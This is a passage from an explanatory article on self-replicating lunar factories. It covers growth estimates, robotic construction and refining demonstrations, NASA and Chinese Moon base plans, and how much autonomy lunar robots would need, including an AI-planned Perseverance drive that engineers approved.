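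Assembly could easily become the bottleneck. In the early generations, Metzger and colleagues allow four weeks of one robot's work per machine. A set has about 20 machines, so three robots would need 27 weeks to assemble it, while the parts take 41 weeks to print. If the robots were twice as slow, assembly would take longer than printing. When the team assumed robots three times as slow, the mass landed from Earth rose to 83 tonnes because the industry needed more robots early on. The alternative was to extend the programme by six to eight years.

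Breakdowns matter little if reproduction is fast. With a T of nine months, losing half the machines every year would lengthen the doubling time from about six and a half months to eleven. With the slow printers, losing a quarter each year would stop growth. Metzger and colleagues allow generously for breakdowns by retiring nearly all the equipment after each generation. Their model still assumes that most machines survive for two years, which is doubtful because lunar dust is sharp and clings to everything. It wore and clogged the Apollo astronauts' suits within days. Each excavator in the model weighs about 90 kilograms and, if fully used, would move some 120 tonnes of regolith a year.

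Growth also needs room. Freitas and Merkle describe a hexagonal replicator that can only place copies along its free sides. After a few generations the units in the middle are surrounded, so only those at the edge can reproduce, and growth becomes quadratic instead of exponential. This limit applies to a single spreading factory like NASA's 1980 disc. Metzger's network avoids it by moving parts between separate sites, but needs roads and vehicles to do so. The best ground would still run out early. If ten square kilometres near the poles had sunlight 70% of the time, a factory as spread out as NASA's would fill them after about ten doublings. Covering the entire Moon would take only 22 more.

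Rapid growth also depends on reinvesting output, which leaves less to sell. A factory that devotes half its output to satellites takes twice as long to double its capacity.

Metzger and colleagues state that their estimate excludes the cost of developing the technology and of operating the robots from Earth until they become autonomous. It also covers only the launch to low orbit, not the landing. At $10,000 per kilogram, that launch cost came to about half a billion dollars for 12 tonnes. At SpaceX's target price it would be about $9 million, so whether the project is affordable would now depend on the costs they omitted. Controlling one robot 70% of the time takes about three full-time operators. Sixty robots would need 180 operators, which a company could afford, but 100,000 robots would need 300,000. An industry of that size therefore depends on autonomy as much as on printing speed.

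### Other proposals

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a replicating system for deserts on Earth. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, they wanted to turn carbon dioxide into rock and concluded that the machinery would cost too much unless it built itself. Robots called auxons, 10 to 30 centimetres in size, would run along an electrified track, dig up topsoil, refine it in ovens at up to 2,300°C and build more robots and solar panels. Once the colony was large enough, it would switch all its capacity to useful work. Freitas and Merkle report a doubling time of three to six months, but they note that Lackner and Wendt never listed what the auxons were made of. Without that list, no one can check whether the soil could supply the parts.

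Freitas and Merkle also plotted replication time against mass and found that smaller replicators tend to be faster. Their chart includes the auxons (about 20 kilograms, four and a half months), NASA's lunar factory (100 tonnes, one year) and a space probe (443 tonnes, 54 years). They describe all three as close to a trend in which replication time rises with the fourth root of mass. The evidence for this trend in machines is weak, because the probe is about four times as heavy as the factory but takes 54 times as long, and all three times come from proposals.

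*Lunar-Based Self-Replicating Solar Factory* (Lewis-Weber, 2016) proposes a self-replicating factory on the Moon to make solar power satellites, which would beam electricity to Earth. Lewis-Weber argues that the costs of launch and wireless transmission make such satellites more expensive than fossil fuel if they come from Earth. Making them on the Moon would address the launch cost, but any output used for satellites would not be available to expand the factory.

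Ellery, in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* (2017), calculated that one self-replicating machine on the Moon could lead to about a million within six years. He assumed a generation of six months. In his worked example, each machine produces two offspring per generation, so the population triples each time and reaches about 530,000 after 12 generations. With one offspring each, it would reach 4,096. Ellery argues more broadly that exponential growth outpaces the discount investors apply to distant income. This is true if growth is fast enough, but money earning 10% a year doubles in just over seven years, so a factory that takes ten years to double would do worse.

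### Estimates for robots on Earth

The estimates from 2025 and 2026 concern factories on Earth that run without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) used two methods to estimate growth in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought. The first compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, so it would need about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would reduce this to a year or less.

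The comparison also casts doubt on Metzger's figures. American manufacturing produces about half its own value in a year, while the first lunar set would produce more than three times its own mass. Value and mass aren't the same, and the lunar set has hardly any buildings, but a gap this large suggests that the model underestimates the equipment's mass or overestimates its speed.

Davidson and Hadshar's other method asks how soon a humanoid robot earns back its price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the productivity would earn $240,000, so it would repay a cost of $100,000 in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) arrives at six months by similar reasoning. But new factories for the robots would normally take one or two years to build, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to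 one to two years before counting savings from AI labour. They settle on roughly a year in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix. Payback is the weaker of the two methods because it relies on today's wages, which would probably fall as robots multiplied, and because there is no paid work on the Moon for a robot to take over.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. The data came from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With full automation and 2017 production methods, Binder gets a doubling time of about one year, or well under two years with construction delays. Avoiding fossil fuels would bring it closer to two years, and reinvesting only half of output would make it 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part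 3*, from the same series, lowers the central estimate to between four and eight months by allowing for changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, outside investment makes growth happen sooner but doesn't change its long-run rate. The same applies on the Moon. At a fixed growth rate, landing twice as much equipment lets industry reach a given size only one doubling time sooner.

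The economists Jones and Tonetti argue, in a paper they mark as very preliminary, that the tasks left to people limit output even when machines do most of the work. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks. If production doubled every year, they would have a little over four years to do so. The remaining human tasks would limit growth in the same way as the Moon's imports, and it isn't obvious that the hardest ones could be automated that quickly. The person who posted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses prove an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

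Actual production is still far from this. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers built 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and had been doubling output every six months. They consider this trend unreliable because it starts from so few robots. Production of industrial robot arms, a mature product, doubles about every eight years. All of this growth is in the output of human-run factories, where robots contribute little to their own production.

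Denain and Rivière also identify precision reducers as a bottleneck in making humanoids. These gearboxes let a small motor move a heavy limb, and each robot needs 20 to 40 of them. Current world output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. Suppliers on Earth can expand, but a lunar factory that made its own robots would have to produce these gearboxes as well as the chips.

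Binder's result assumes a complete industrial economy, with ores, water, air and roads. Applying Metzger's corrections to a doubling time of one year gives a rough idea of what the result would mean on the Moon. If Binder's factories ran around the clock, a lunar industry would double in 1.4 years with polar sunlight and in 2.5 years elsewhere. With crude materials, these doubling times would rise to 3.6 years and just over six years. Over two decades, a lunar industry would grow about 16,000-fold at the fastest of these rates and ninefold at the slowest.

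## What robots have built so far

All of these growth rates assume that robots can do every job in the factory. No robot has yet built a structure on the Moon or made metal from lunar soil there. Researchers have demonstrated many of the jobs separately, mostly on Earth, but people almost always supplied the finished parts, fixed the faults, or both.

### Building in orbit

In 2026 a robot assembled part of an antenna in orbit from loose pieces. The robot, ASTRA, comes from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid for it. Nield (2026), in *A Robot Just Built a Structure in Space All on Its Own*, calls this a first for space construction. Engineers on Earth helped throughout, so the title overstates the robot's independence.

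*Caltech’s ASTRA robot built a truss bay in orbit. What’s next?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes ASTRA, a box of about one cubic metre that was launched on 30 March 2026. Inside it, a robot on rails takes composite tubes and aluminium joints from dispensers and connects them on a plate that holds each piece in position. It then pushes the finished section, called a bay, out of the box to make room for the next. The antenna is 1.4 metres across and needs 11 bays. Caltech assembled two before launch and the robot built the third. The team thinks the other eight are unlikely to be ready before the mission ends in December.

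The robot followed a fixed sequence. Engineers sent the commands and checked photographs after each step. When something went wrong, they reproduced the fault on a duplicate robot in their laboratory, found a workaround and sent it up. They could contact the spacecraft seven or eight times a day, for about 15 minutes each time. DARPA had promised in early 2025 that the experiment would involve no human engagement once it was in orbit.

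Caltech (2026) announced the third bay on 5 November, seven months after launch. Those seven months are a poor guide to the robot's working speed, since the spacecraft that hosts ASTRA carries ten payloads, according to its operator Momentus, and much of the time went into waiting and diagnosis. Still, ASTRA's progress falls far short of the "almost unlimited amounts of labor" that Jensen (2024), in *Design Limits on Large Space Stations*, expects automation to provide for stations more than ten kilometres in radius. With ASTRA, the scarce labour was the engineers', and a structure with more joints would give them more faults to diagnose.

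Even the full ring of 11 bays would be only a frame. The design that Suh, Dassanayake and colleagues (2024) published also has two nets, one of which carries the reflective surface, and ties that pull the nets into shape. The method is attractive because the robot works on only one bay at a time, so the box doesn't have to grow with the structure. DARPA hopes to build structures hundreds of metres or even kilometres long.

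In the late 1990s, operators on the ground used an arm on the Japanese satellite ETS-VII to practise joining pieces of a truss. Dextre, a two-armed Canadian robot outside the International Space Station, has replaced failed electrical boxes since 2011, also under ground control. The company GITAI tested an arm inside one of the station's airlocks in 2021, and in early 2024 a pair of its arms, each 1.5 metres long, handled bolts and connectors outside. GITAI's arms worked on practice panels, so the tests showed that a robot can do the movements but built nothing useful.

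OSAM-1, NASA's most ambitious plan for robotic assembly, never flew. The mission would have refuelled Landsat 7, an old satellite not designed to be refuelled, and assembled a three-metre antenna from seven pieces. It would have used technology from Dragonfly, a project to let satellites assemble their own large antennas. NASA reported that Dragonfly passed its first major test on the ground.

NASA cancelled OSAM-1 in March 2024 because of technical problems, rising costs and delays. It also said the industry was losing interest in refuelling satellites like Landsat 7, so no partner had committed to the mission. Five months earlier, NASA's inspector general had warned that the cost would exceed $2 billion and put much of the blame on the contractor, Maxar. The cancellation also ended the mission's antenna test, but it isn't evidence against robotic assembly, because the missing partner was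 a problem for refuelling.

Another experiment in DARPA's programme is due to go to the space station before the end of 2026, Nield reports. A machine from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign heats a liquid, which then hardens by itself into long solid tubes, according to DARPA's *NOM4D*. A rocket could carry a compact tank of the liquid instead of bulky beams. Astronauts will run the test. When DARPA (2022) launched the programme, it also wanted to use lunar material for manufacturing in orbit, but both 2026 experiments use material from Earth.

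### Building blocks in the laboratory

Robots have needed less help on the ground. In January 2024, NASA published the results of ARMADAS, a project at its Ames Research Center in California. Three robots built a shelter about the size of a shed from blocks called voxels, which look like wire-frame footballs with flat faces. The voxels are made of carbon-fibre plastic, and each face measures 304.8 millimetres, according to *Supplementary Materials for Ultralight, strong, and self-reprogrammable mechanical metamaterials* (Gregg et al., 2024).

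Two of the robots moved like inchworms over the outside of the structure and placed the blocks, while a third crawled around inside and fastened them. Big Think's *NASA tests autonomous space robots for off-world construction* reports that they used 256 blocks and took 100 hours, or about 23 minutes per block. NASA gave them the plan of the shelter, and their software worked out the steps.

The robots did this without cameras because the structure is a regular grid. A robot can line itself up with the grid at every step, so small errors in its position don't add up. The precision came from the blocks, which people had moulded and bolted together beforehand. People had also built in the fasteners, which the robot only had to turn.

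At the same pace, three robots would need more than two years to build a square platform 70 metres on each side and one block thick, using about 50,000 blocks. More robots could share the work, but someone would still have to make and deliver the blocks. NASA would eventually like to make them from lunar material. NASA's *Lunar Robots* (2026) includes ARMADAS among the technologies for the agency's planned Moon Base. However, the robots built the shelter indoors and in Earth's gravity.

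### Digging

Robots have dug up very little of the Moon. The Chinese landers Chang'e-5 and Chang'e-6 collected a total of about 3.7 kilograms of regolith, in 2020 and 2024. In March 2025 a lander carrying a NASA drill tipped onto its side on the Moon, so its operators could extend the drill but could not reach the ground with it.

For larger amounts, NASA has built a digger called IPEx, which weighs about 30 kilograms. It is designed to move ten tonnes of regolith in one lunar day, the two weeks between sunrise and sunset. Over a year that would be more than 120 tonnes, about as much as an excavator three times as heavy digs in Metzger's model, so the model's digging rate isn't absurd. But only a long test on the Moon would show whether a machine could keep that up for two years in lunar dust.

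Students compete every year to build similar machines in NASA's Lunabotics Challenge. In May 2026 their robots dug up simulated regolith and piled it into berms, the low walls that would protect a base from debris. NASA describes the 47 robots as remote-controlled, although the judges also gave points for autonomy. The winning robot, from the University of Virginia, lost a wheel during its first run in the finals. NASA (2026) reports that the students reconfigured the robot to run on three wheels, kept digging, and had metal spares ready. A lunar digger would need software that could make the same adjustment, and another robot nearby with a spare wheel.

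Carnegie Mellon University and the lander company Astrobotic have worked on robot autonomy. Moon Daily's *Astrobotic and CMU advance distributed nav system for Moon missions* reports that, in a simulated mission, four self-driving rovers built a circular berm around a landing site. The team tested navigation in a real quarry. Each rover estimates its position with cameras and laser scanners and shares the estimate by radio, which improves the estimates of all the others. This would help a fleet of diggers navigate, but it doesn't solve the problem of dust and wear.

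### From regolith to metal, solar cells and bricks

More than 40% of regolith by mass is oxygen, bound to silicon and various metals. Separating them could supply a factory with metal as well as oxygen for rocket fuel. Researchers have done this on a small scale with simulant, an artificial regolith made from rocks on Earth.

In 2019 a team from the University of Glasgow, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the British company Metalysis put simulated lunar soil into molten salt at 950°C and passed a current through it. After 50 hours the soil had lost 96% of its oxygen and become a mixture of metal alloys. The team captured only about a third of the oxygen. The rest corroded the reactor, which would be a serious problem for a machine that has to run for years without a replacement. In 2023 NASA melted simulated lunar soil with a laser in a vacuum chamber and drew off the oxygen as carbon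 monoxide. That method consumes carbon, which is scarce on the Moon, so a factory would have to recover nearly all of the carbon from the gas.

In 2023 Blue Origin announced that it had made working solar cells, including their protective glass, from simulant. The company melts the simulant at more than 1,600°C and uses an electric current to separate iron, silicon and aluminium. In September 2025 it completed the main design review for a larger system, which it planned to run autonomously in simulated lunar conditions in 2026.

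Blue Origin reports that its silicon is more than 99.999% pure. That is pure enough for solar cells, but chipmakers typically want no more than about one impure atom in a billion, roughly 10,000 times fewer. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for making power on the Moon than for making computers there. It also comes from a laboratory on Earth, where staff can prepare the feedstock and replace worn electrodes. A refinery on the Moon would have to adjust to regolith that varies from place to place.

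Chinese researchers have concentrated on bricks, which require heat but no chemical separation. In 2025 the Deep Space Exploration Laboratory in Hefei presented a printer that collects sunlight with a curved mirror, sends it through optical fibres and melts simulant at over 1,300°C. A group at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan made bricks that it described as about three times as strong as ordinary ones. China sent samples to its space station in November 2024 to test how radiation and extreme temperatures affect them, and the first batch came back a year later. People had made all of these bricks on Earth, so the experiment tested only their durability.

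The next step is Chang'e-8, a robotic mission to the area around the Moon's south pole that China has scheduled for 2029. It is supposed to make bricks from real regolith, and it will carry a robot from a team led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that can move instruments around. If this works, the bricks will be the first construction material made on another world. They could be used in walls, roads or landing pads, but a factory would still need another source of machine parts such as motors and bearings.

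Making metal parts in space has barely begun. In 2024 a printer that Airbus built for ESA produced the first steel parts on the International Space Station, using wire brought from Earth. Each part weighed less than 250 grams and took two to four weeks to print, partly because the printer could run for only four hours a day. While running, it made less than five grams an hour. The printers in Metzger's model make half a kilogram an hour, about a hundred times as much.

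### Machines that make parts of themselves

Early versions of the RepRap printer could print roughly half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. The owner has to assemble the printer.

Other researchers have built robots that can assemble robots. In 2005 a group at Cornell University built a tower of four motorised cubes that could bend over, pick up more cubes and stack them into a second tower within a few minutes. The second tower could do the same. The researchers put each new cube in a fixed place within the tower's reach, and the tower made none of its own parts. The tower would therefore pass the "Fertility Test" from NASA's 1980 study.

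*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, from 2022, describes a more flexible design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The robots build on a grid of voxels that can carry power and signals, so the same kit of blocks, joints and grippers can form a structure or another robot. A single robot with a large job could first assemble helpers, including bigger ones that carry more at a time. In space, mission operators could therefore decide after launch how many robots they want. But the voxels are made of circuit boards and the joints contain servo motors. The robots can't make either, so all their parts again had to be supplied.

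Later work in this line of research has put construction first. The inchworm robot in *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) consists of four types of module: powered joints, spacers, gripping feet and carriers for the blocks. Two of these robots can pass a block between them. The ends of the modules have small heaters that melt solder, so a robot could one day join modules into another robot, but the paper leaves this for future work. In *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (September 2026), Neil Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, still listed self-reproducing robots as work in progress.

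In 2025 a group at Columbia University described what it called "robot metabolism". Its robots are made of magnetic bars that can lengthen and shorten, and they can grow by picking up loose bars or taking them from other robots. A pyramid-shaped robot moved down a slope about two thirds faster after adding a bar as a walking stick. Reusing bars could also help with repair, because working robots could take parts from broken ones. But the robots only reuse bars that the researchers made, and don't produce new ones.

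Only one machine in this group makes a good share of its own parts, and it can't assemble them. The robots that can assemble themselves don't make any of their parts. Nobody has combined the two abilities, even on a workbench with a supply of plastic, motors and chips. That experiment would be much cheaper than a lunar mission, and we would learn more about self-replication from it than from another robot that stacks ready-made modules.

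### The government bases

NASA's plan for a Moon Base near the south pole has a budget of $20 billion and three phases. FOX 35 Orlando's *Life on the moon?* gives these figures:

| Phase | Years | Landings | Cargo in tonnes | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to 2029 | 21 | 4 | Tests and scouting |
| 2 | 2029 to 2032 | 24 | 60 | Early infrastructure |
| 3 | from 2032 | 26 | 150 | Permanent habitation |

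All the cargo in the first phase weighs about half as much as the first set of equipment in Metzger's model. The first two phases together would fall well short of the 100-tonne seed from 1980, even if all their cargo were equipment for the seed. The number of landings is also uncertain, because *Lunar Robots* mentions up to 30 robotic landings in 2027 alone, which doesn't fit with 21 by 2029. Even 21 looks optimistic, because only one of the first four landers that companies flew for NASA landed upright.

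NASA still aims to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028. *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (Beckinger, 2026) repeated that date in October. Before then, robots are supposed to scout the area and deliver vehicles. Four drones will hop around the area and map possible sites, and two companies are building rovers of about one tonne each, according to Business Standard's *Nasa unveils 3-phase plan for permanent moon base; 3 missions this year*. When no astronauts are present, the rovers will drive themselves or take commands from Earth. NASA removed the robotic arm from the requirements to get the rovers sooner. Without an arm, a rover can carry equipment to a site but can't connect it.

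NPR's *NASA lays out moon base plans with landers, buggies and drones* (2026) reports that the moon base's power grid comes in the second phase, with permanent habitats following in the 2030s. ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026) gives 2032 as the target for a permanent human presence. NASA's first astronauts would therefore arrive before any serious construction, and none of the hardware it ordered in May 2026 is a construction robot.

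China wants to land astronauts by 2030 and to complete a basic research station with Russia and other partners by 2035. Chang'e-7 is to look for ice near the Moon's south pole before the astronauts arrive, and Chang'e-8 is to test brick-making about a year before they land. If China and the United States kept to their schedules, China would have tested a building material on the Moon before its first crew landed, while NASA would have better maps and more vehicles. Neither plan includes a factory that makes its own equipment.

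### How much of a seed factory exists

For each main job of a seed factory, the table compares the best demonstration with what a lunar factory would still need.

| Job | Best demonstration | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Dig | Two Chinese landers collected 3.7 kilograms on the Moon; heavier diggers have worked only on Earth | Moving tonnes of regolith a month, for years, in lunar dust |
| Refine | Laboratories have extracted oxygen, metals and silicon from simulant | Continuous operation on the Moon with real regolith and no staff |
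| Make parts | A printer on the space station made small steel parts from Earth-made wire | Metal from regolith, about a hundred times the speed, and finishing to exact dimensions |
| Make chips | None; the closest is Blue Origin's solar cell from simulant | Far purer silicon and an entire chip plant |
| Assemble | ASTRA built one bay in orbit with help from engineers; ARMADAS placed 256 ready-made blocks in a laboratory | Building a working machine, motors and wiring included, from parts made on site |
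| Repair | Dextre replaces boxes outside the space station under human control | Finding an unexpected fault, making the spare part and fitting it without a person |

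## How much robots must decide for themselves

When ASTRA got stuck in orbit, a whole team on Earth could work on the problem because it was their only robot. Thousands of robots on the Moon couldn't each get that much attention. How many people they would need depends on how many decisions the robots leave to people and how long signals take to travel between them.

### Who plans, who approves and who can interrupt

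Robots can work in three modes, which differ in what is left to people:

| Mode | Who plans | Who approves | Who can interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A person, movement by movement | The same person, by making the movement | The same person, after the signal delay |
| Supervised autonomy | A person sets the goal and the robot works out the movements | A person, for each goal or each step | A person who is watching, or the robot if it detects a fault |
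| Full autonomy | The robot, including the choice of tasks | Nobody | The robot, or a person who happens to notice |

A robot can change modes from one task to the next. People may still be able to stop a fully autonomous robot, but it can work without anyone watching.

Most large construction in orbit has used teleoperation. Terry Fong, a roboticist at NASA, counts the big arms on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station among "construction-class" robots. Astronauts usually operated these arms from a few metres away, so signal delay was not a problem.

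### Working with a delay

A signal's delay can depend more on its route than on the distance between sender and receiver. The space station is 400 kilometres up, so a radio signal could go straight down and back in less than a hundredth of a second. In 2015 the astronaut Andreas Mogensen controlled a rover in the Netherlands from the station. His commands went through relay satellites, New Mexico, Houston and a transatlantic cable, a path of nearly 90,000 kilometres. The round trip took almost a second, according to ESA's *Communication setup for Interact Centaur experiment* (2015).

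Mogensen's joystick pushed back when the robot's arm touched something. This feedback makes delicate work easier, but a delay can make the control unstable, because the operator feels the contact late, keeps pushing and then overcorrects. An older paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay*, describes such control as infeasible with delays of half a second to two seconds. Mogensen nevertheless pushed a metal pin into a hole with less than a millimetre to spare, with a delay that the contractor Danish Aerospace Company puts at up to 0.8 seconds. He used special control software and a predictive display, which shows the operator where the robot should be before the real pictures arrive.

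A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back. An operator who waited for a new picture after each small movement would spend at least 50 seconds waiting during a job with 20 movements. Metzger and colleagues suggest that the operator work in a virtual copy of the site instead. The robot on the Moon imitates what the operator does there, and software regularly updates the copy to match the real scene without confusing the operator. They expect this to work even for screwing parts together by hand, and they note that surgeons are developing similar methods for operating at a distance. But the copy can be wrong. If a bolt jams on the Moon but turns smoothly in the virtual copy, the robot has to notice and stop by itself.

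Another solution is to send the robot goals instead of movements. eoPortal's *ISS Utilization* contrasts this with force-feedback control. Force feedback needs a fast connection, while goals need a robot that can work out the details on site. Recent software lets people give some of these instructions in ordinary language. In *OWLS*, Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026) use a written description of safe ground to score every pixel of a camera image, then plan the fastest path across the terrain. They tested this on a real rover, indoors and off-road, and on 200 simulated terrains with Moon and Mars rovers.

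An operator can both set a robot's goals and supervise it live if the delay is short. Fong told Davis (2015) that with a delay of about a second, an operator can give high-level commands, watch the robot carry them out and switch modes as soon as it has a problem. This should also work on the Moon, though a little less smoothly. It is impossible on Mars, where a signal's round trip takes about 6 to 44 minutes. The round trip to the asteroid belt takes about 20 to 70 minutes.

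Even on the Moon, a robot can lose contact with its operators. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) lists "communication shadows" among the places that NASA's ice-hunting rover VIPER must avoid. A mining robot might have to work in such a place, and without a relay satellite or a nearby mast, it would have to make decisions there without human help.

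### Astronauts in charge of robot teams

In the Surface Avatar experiments, ESA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested how well one person could switch between modes and robots. Astronauts on the space station commanded robots in a mock Martian landscape in Germany. In 2023 Frank Rubio had three robots to command for two hours and could choose how much each did by itself. He used a humanoid robot to unload a lander and install a seismic sensor, as DLR (2023) reported.

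Jonny Kim commanded four robots in the last session, on 24 July 2025. He completed all the tasks, including the optional ones, in two and a half hours, according to DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025). A photograph dated 21 July shows him testing the controls (NASA, 2025).

ESA's four-legged robot Spot looked for sample containers by itself and carried them to a transfer station. Kim then used both direct control and preset commands to have the humanoid take them to the lander. ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands* reports that Spot once failed to grab a container, detected the failure and succeeded on the next try.

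The team had deliberately jammed one leg of a smaller robot, Bert. Kim had Bert try several ways of walking and rated them until it found one that worked on three legs. He then steered it through a cave with a joystick.

Kim's session suggests that a person with little training can change modes quickly, which would be useful on the Moon when a robot gets into trouble. It does not establish that one person can run four robots at once. An ESA engineer said that having just two of them move simultaneously "was once our dream". Other staff kept the connection stable, and colleagues stood near the robots on the ground.

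### The Mars drives that an AI model planned

Perseverance, NASA's newest Mars rover, normally follows waypoints chosen by people at JPL, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For the drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, chose the waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026).

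That release and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe the following steps:

1. Engineers gave the model images from orbit, data on slopes and information from years of driving rovers.
2. The model identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path, revised it and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.
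3. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions.
4. They reviewed the route, made minor changes and sent it to Mars.
5. The rover drove the route. Its own navigation system can steer around obstacles between waypoints.

In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the engineers split the route there into shorter segments. Anthropic writes that the model hadn't seen these pictures, while JPL states that the model used the same images and data as human planners. If Anthropic is right, the correction is weak evidence about the model's judgement, but it shows why people should check a plan against information the planner didn't have.

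JPL also describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", but this is true only of the draft. The AI planned the route, people approved it, and during the drive only the rover could have stopped itself in time. This is still supervised autonomy, although people did less of the planning.

According to Anthropic, which has an interest in a good result, JPL's engineers estimate that the method would halve the time they spend planning routes. Two drives are too few to test that estimate. JPL hasn't made the method routine. Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, wrote in October that the team was still exploring how generative AI could help plan routes.

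### How much Perseverance does by itself

Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* puts the share for its predecessors Spirit and Opportunity at about 5%. Maimone and colleagues also break Perseverance's distance down by driving mode. It drove 75% of the distance in the mode in which it avoids obstacles by itself, and this figure is a better measure of how much the rover decides. For another 23%, it followed a path from Earth without reacting to obstacles.

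Even so, the team that operates the rover's wheels, arm and drill has had up to 60 engineers. Much of their work is dealing with situations the software can't handle. For about two months in 2024, the rover couldn't drive itself because the ground was too rocky or sloped by more than the permitted 16 degrees. After thousands of simulations, the team raised the limit to 24 degrees. Later that year, the rover crossed ground so featureless that its cameras failed to track its movement 34 times within 75 metres. The engineers had to relax a safety rule to get it across.

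Autonomy also requires fast chips, and radiation damages them. Perseverance finds its own position on a map using a commercial processor that is more than 20 times as fast as its main computers but has no protection against radiation. At least 46 bits of the processor's memory have become unreliable. The engineers block off the bad memory, run the calculation more than once and normally accept the result only if two answers agree to within ten centimetres. On 2 February 2026 the first attempt failed, and the next two gave identical answers. Lunar robots would need similar precautions because the Moon has no atmosphere or global magnetic field to shield them.

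### From teleoperation to autonomy in six generations

Metzger and colleagues expected robots to become more independent as the lunar industry developed. They borrowed a scale of machine intelligence from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

| Generation | Control | Intelligence | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teleoperation from Earth or from a lunar outpost | Insect | Imports complete machines |
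| 2 and 2.5 | Teleoperation | Lizard | Imports finished boxes, then also makes crude components |
| 3 | Teleoperation with experiments in autonomy | Lizard | Makes circuit boards, imports chips |
| 4 | Close supervision with some teleoperation | Mouse | Builds machines for making chips |
| 5 | Loose supervision | Mouse | Makes chips |
| 6 | Nearly full autonomy | Monkey | Makes everything |

An insect-level robot responds to its sensors in simple, programmed ways. A lizard-level robot recognises what objects are for and moves accordingly. A mouse-level robot learns from success and failure, and a monkey-level robot has a model of the world that includes the intentions of others. A human-level robot can reason abstractly and deal with the unexpected. Metzger and colleagues followed Moravec in expecting lizard-level robots by 2020, mouse-level by 2030, monkey-level by 2040 and human-level by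 2050. They write that mouse-level robots are enough to complete the plan, but their table lists monkey-level robots for the sixth generation, which they expected ten years after mouse-level ones.

The early forecasts look reasonable. Spot's search for containers fits the lizard level. Bert learned to limp from Kim's ratings, which fits the mouse level five years early, though Bert learned only one skill and a person taught it. But the levels haven't arrived in the order the scale set out. Planning a route, writing it as code and revising it take the sort of abstract reasoning that Moravec put at the top, and AI models could do this before any robot had hands as useful as a monkey's. This might not have surprised Moravec, who pointed out in the 1980s that reasoning is easier to automate than perception and movement.

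This changes which jobs people would keep under the plan. AI might soon schedule a factory's work and route its vehicles, but people would still have to free jammed bolts and reconnect loose cables, the jobs that a delay of two and a half seconds makes hardest.

In the table, people also stop supervising the robots closely just as the factory begins to make its own chips. People on Earth would therefore lose control over both the robots' daily work and their supplies at about the same time.

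### Does growth require autonomy?

Metzger and colleagues argue that teleoperation can only be a first stage. They have three reasons:

- **Labour** costs rise with the number of robots.
- **Bandwidth**, the amount of data that the radio or laser links can carry, has to rise as well.
- **Expansion** to the asteroid belt makes direct control impossible.

They expect the virtual copy to make the delay to the Moon manageable, so they don't include the delay among their reasons. It is manageable at least for driving. In 1973 a Soviet crew of five on Earth drove the rover Lunokhod 2 39 kilometres across the Moon in about four months, with far worse cameras than today's and no virtual copy of the site. People on Earth can therefore steer robots on the Moon, and can certainly supervise them. An operator at a lunar outpost would notice no delay, but would cost far more to support than one on Earth.

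The Soviet crew also illustrates the problem with labour, as it took five people to drive one rover. Suppose that an industry has 100,000 robots, the upper figure in Metzger's model, and that they work day and night. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post continuously takes just over four people who work 40 hours each, or about five with holidays, illness and training. If each of them costs $100,000 a year, the wages come to:

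| Operators on duty | Posts | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per robot | 100,000 | 500,000 | $50 billion |
| One per ten robots | 10,000 | 50,000 | $5 billion |
| One per hundred robots | 1,000 | 5,000 | $500 million |

With one operator per robot, a year's wages would be $50 billion, compared with a total budget of $20 billion for NASA's Moon Base. For a base with only sixty robots, annual wages would be $30 million.

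Cheaper launches make operators more expensive relative to the launch. An assembly robot in Metzger's model weighs 150 kilograms, so landing it requires launching about 600 kilograms into low orbit. At $10,000 per kilogram, that launch costs $6 million, six times what the robot's five operators earn in two years. At SpaceX's target price, it costs $111,000, about a ninth of their two-year earnings. Neither figure includes the robot or the landing, but a company launching at that target price would have a strong incentive to spend less on operators.

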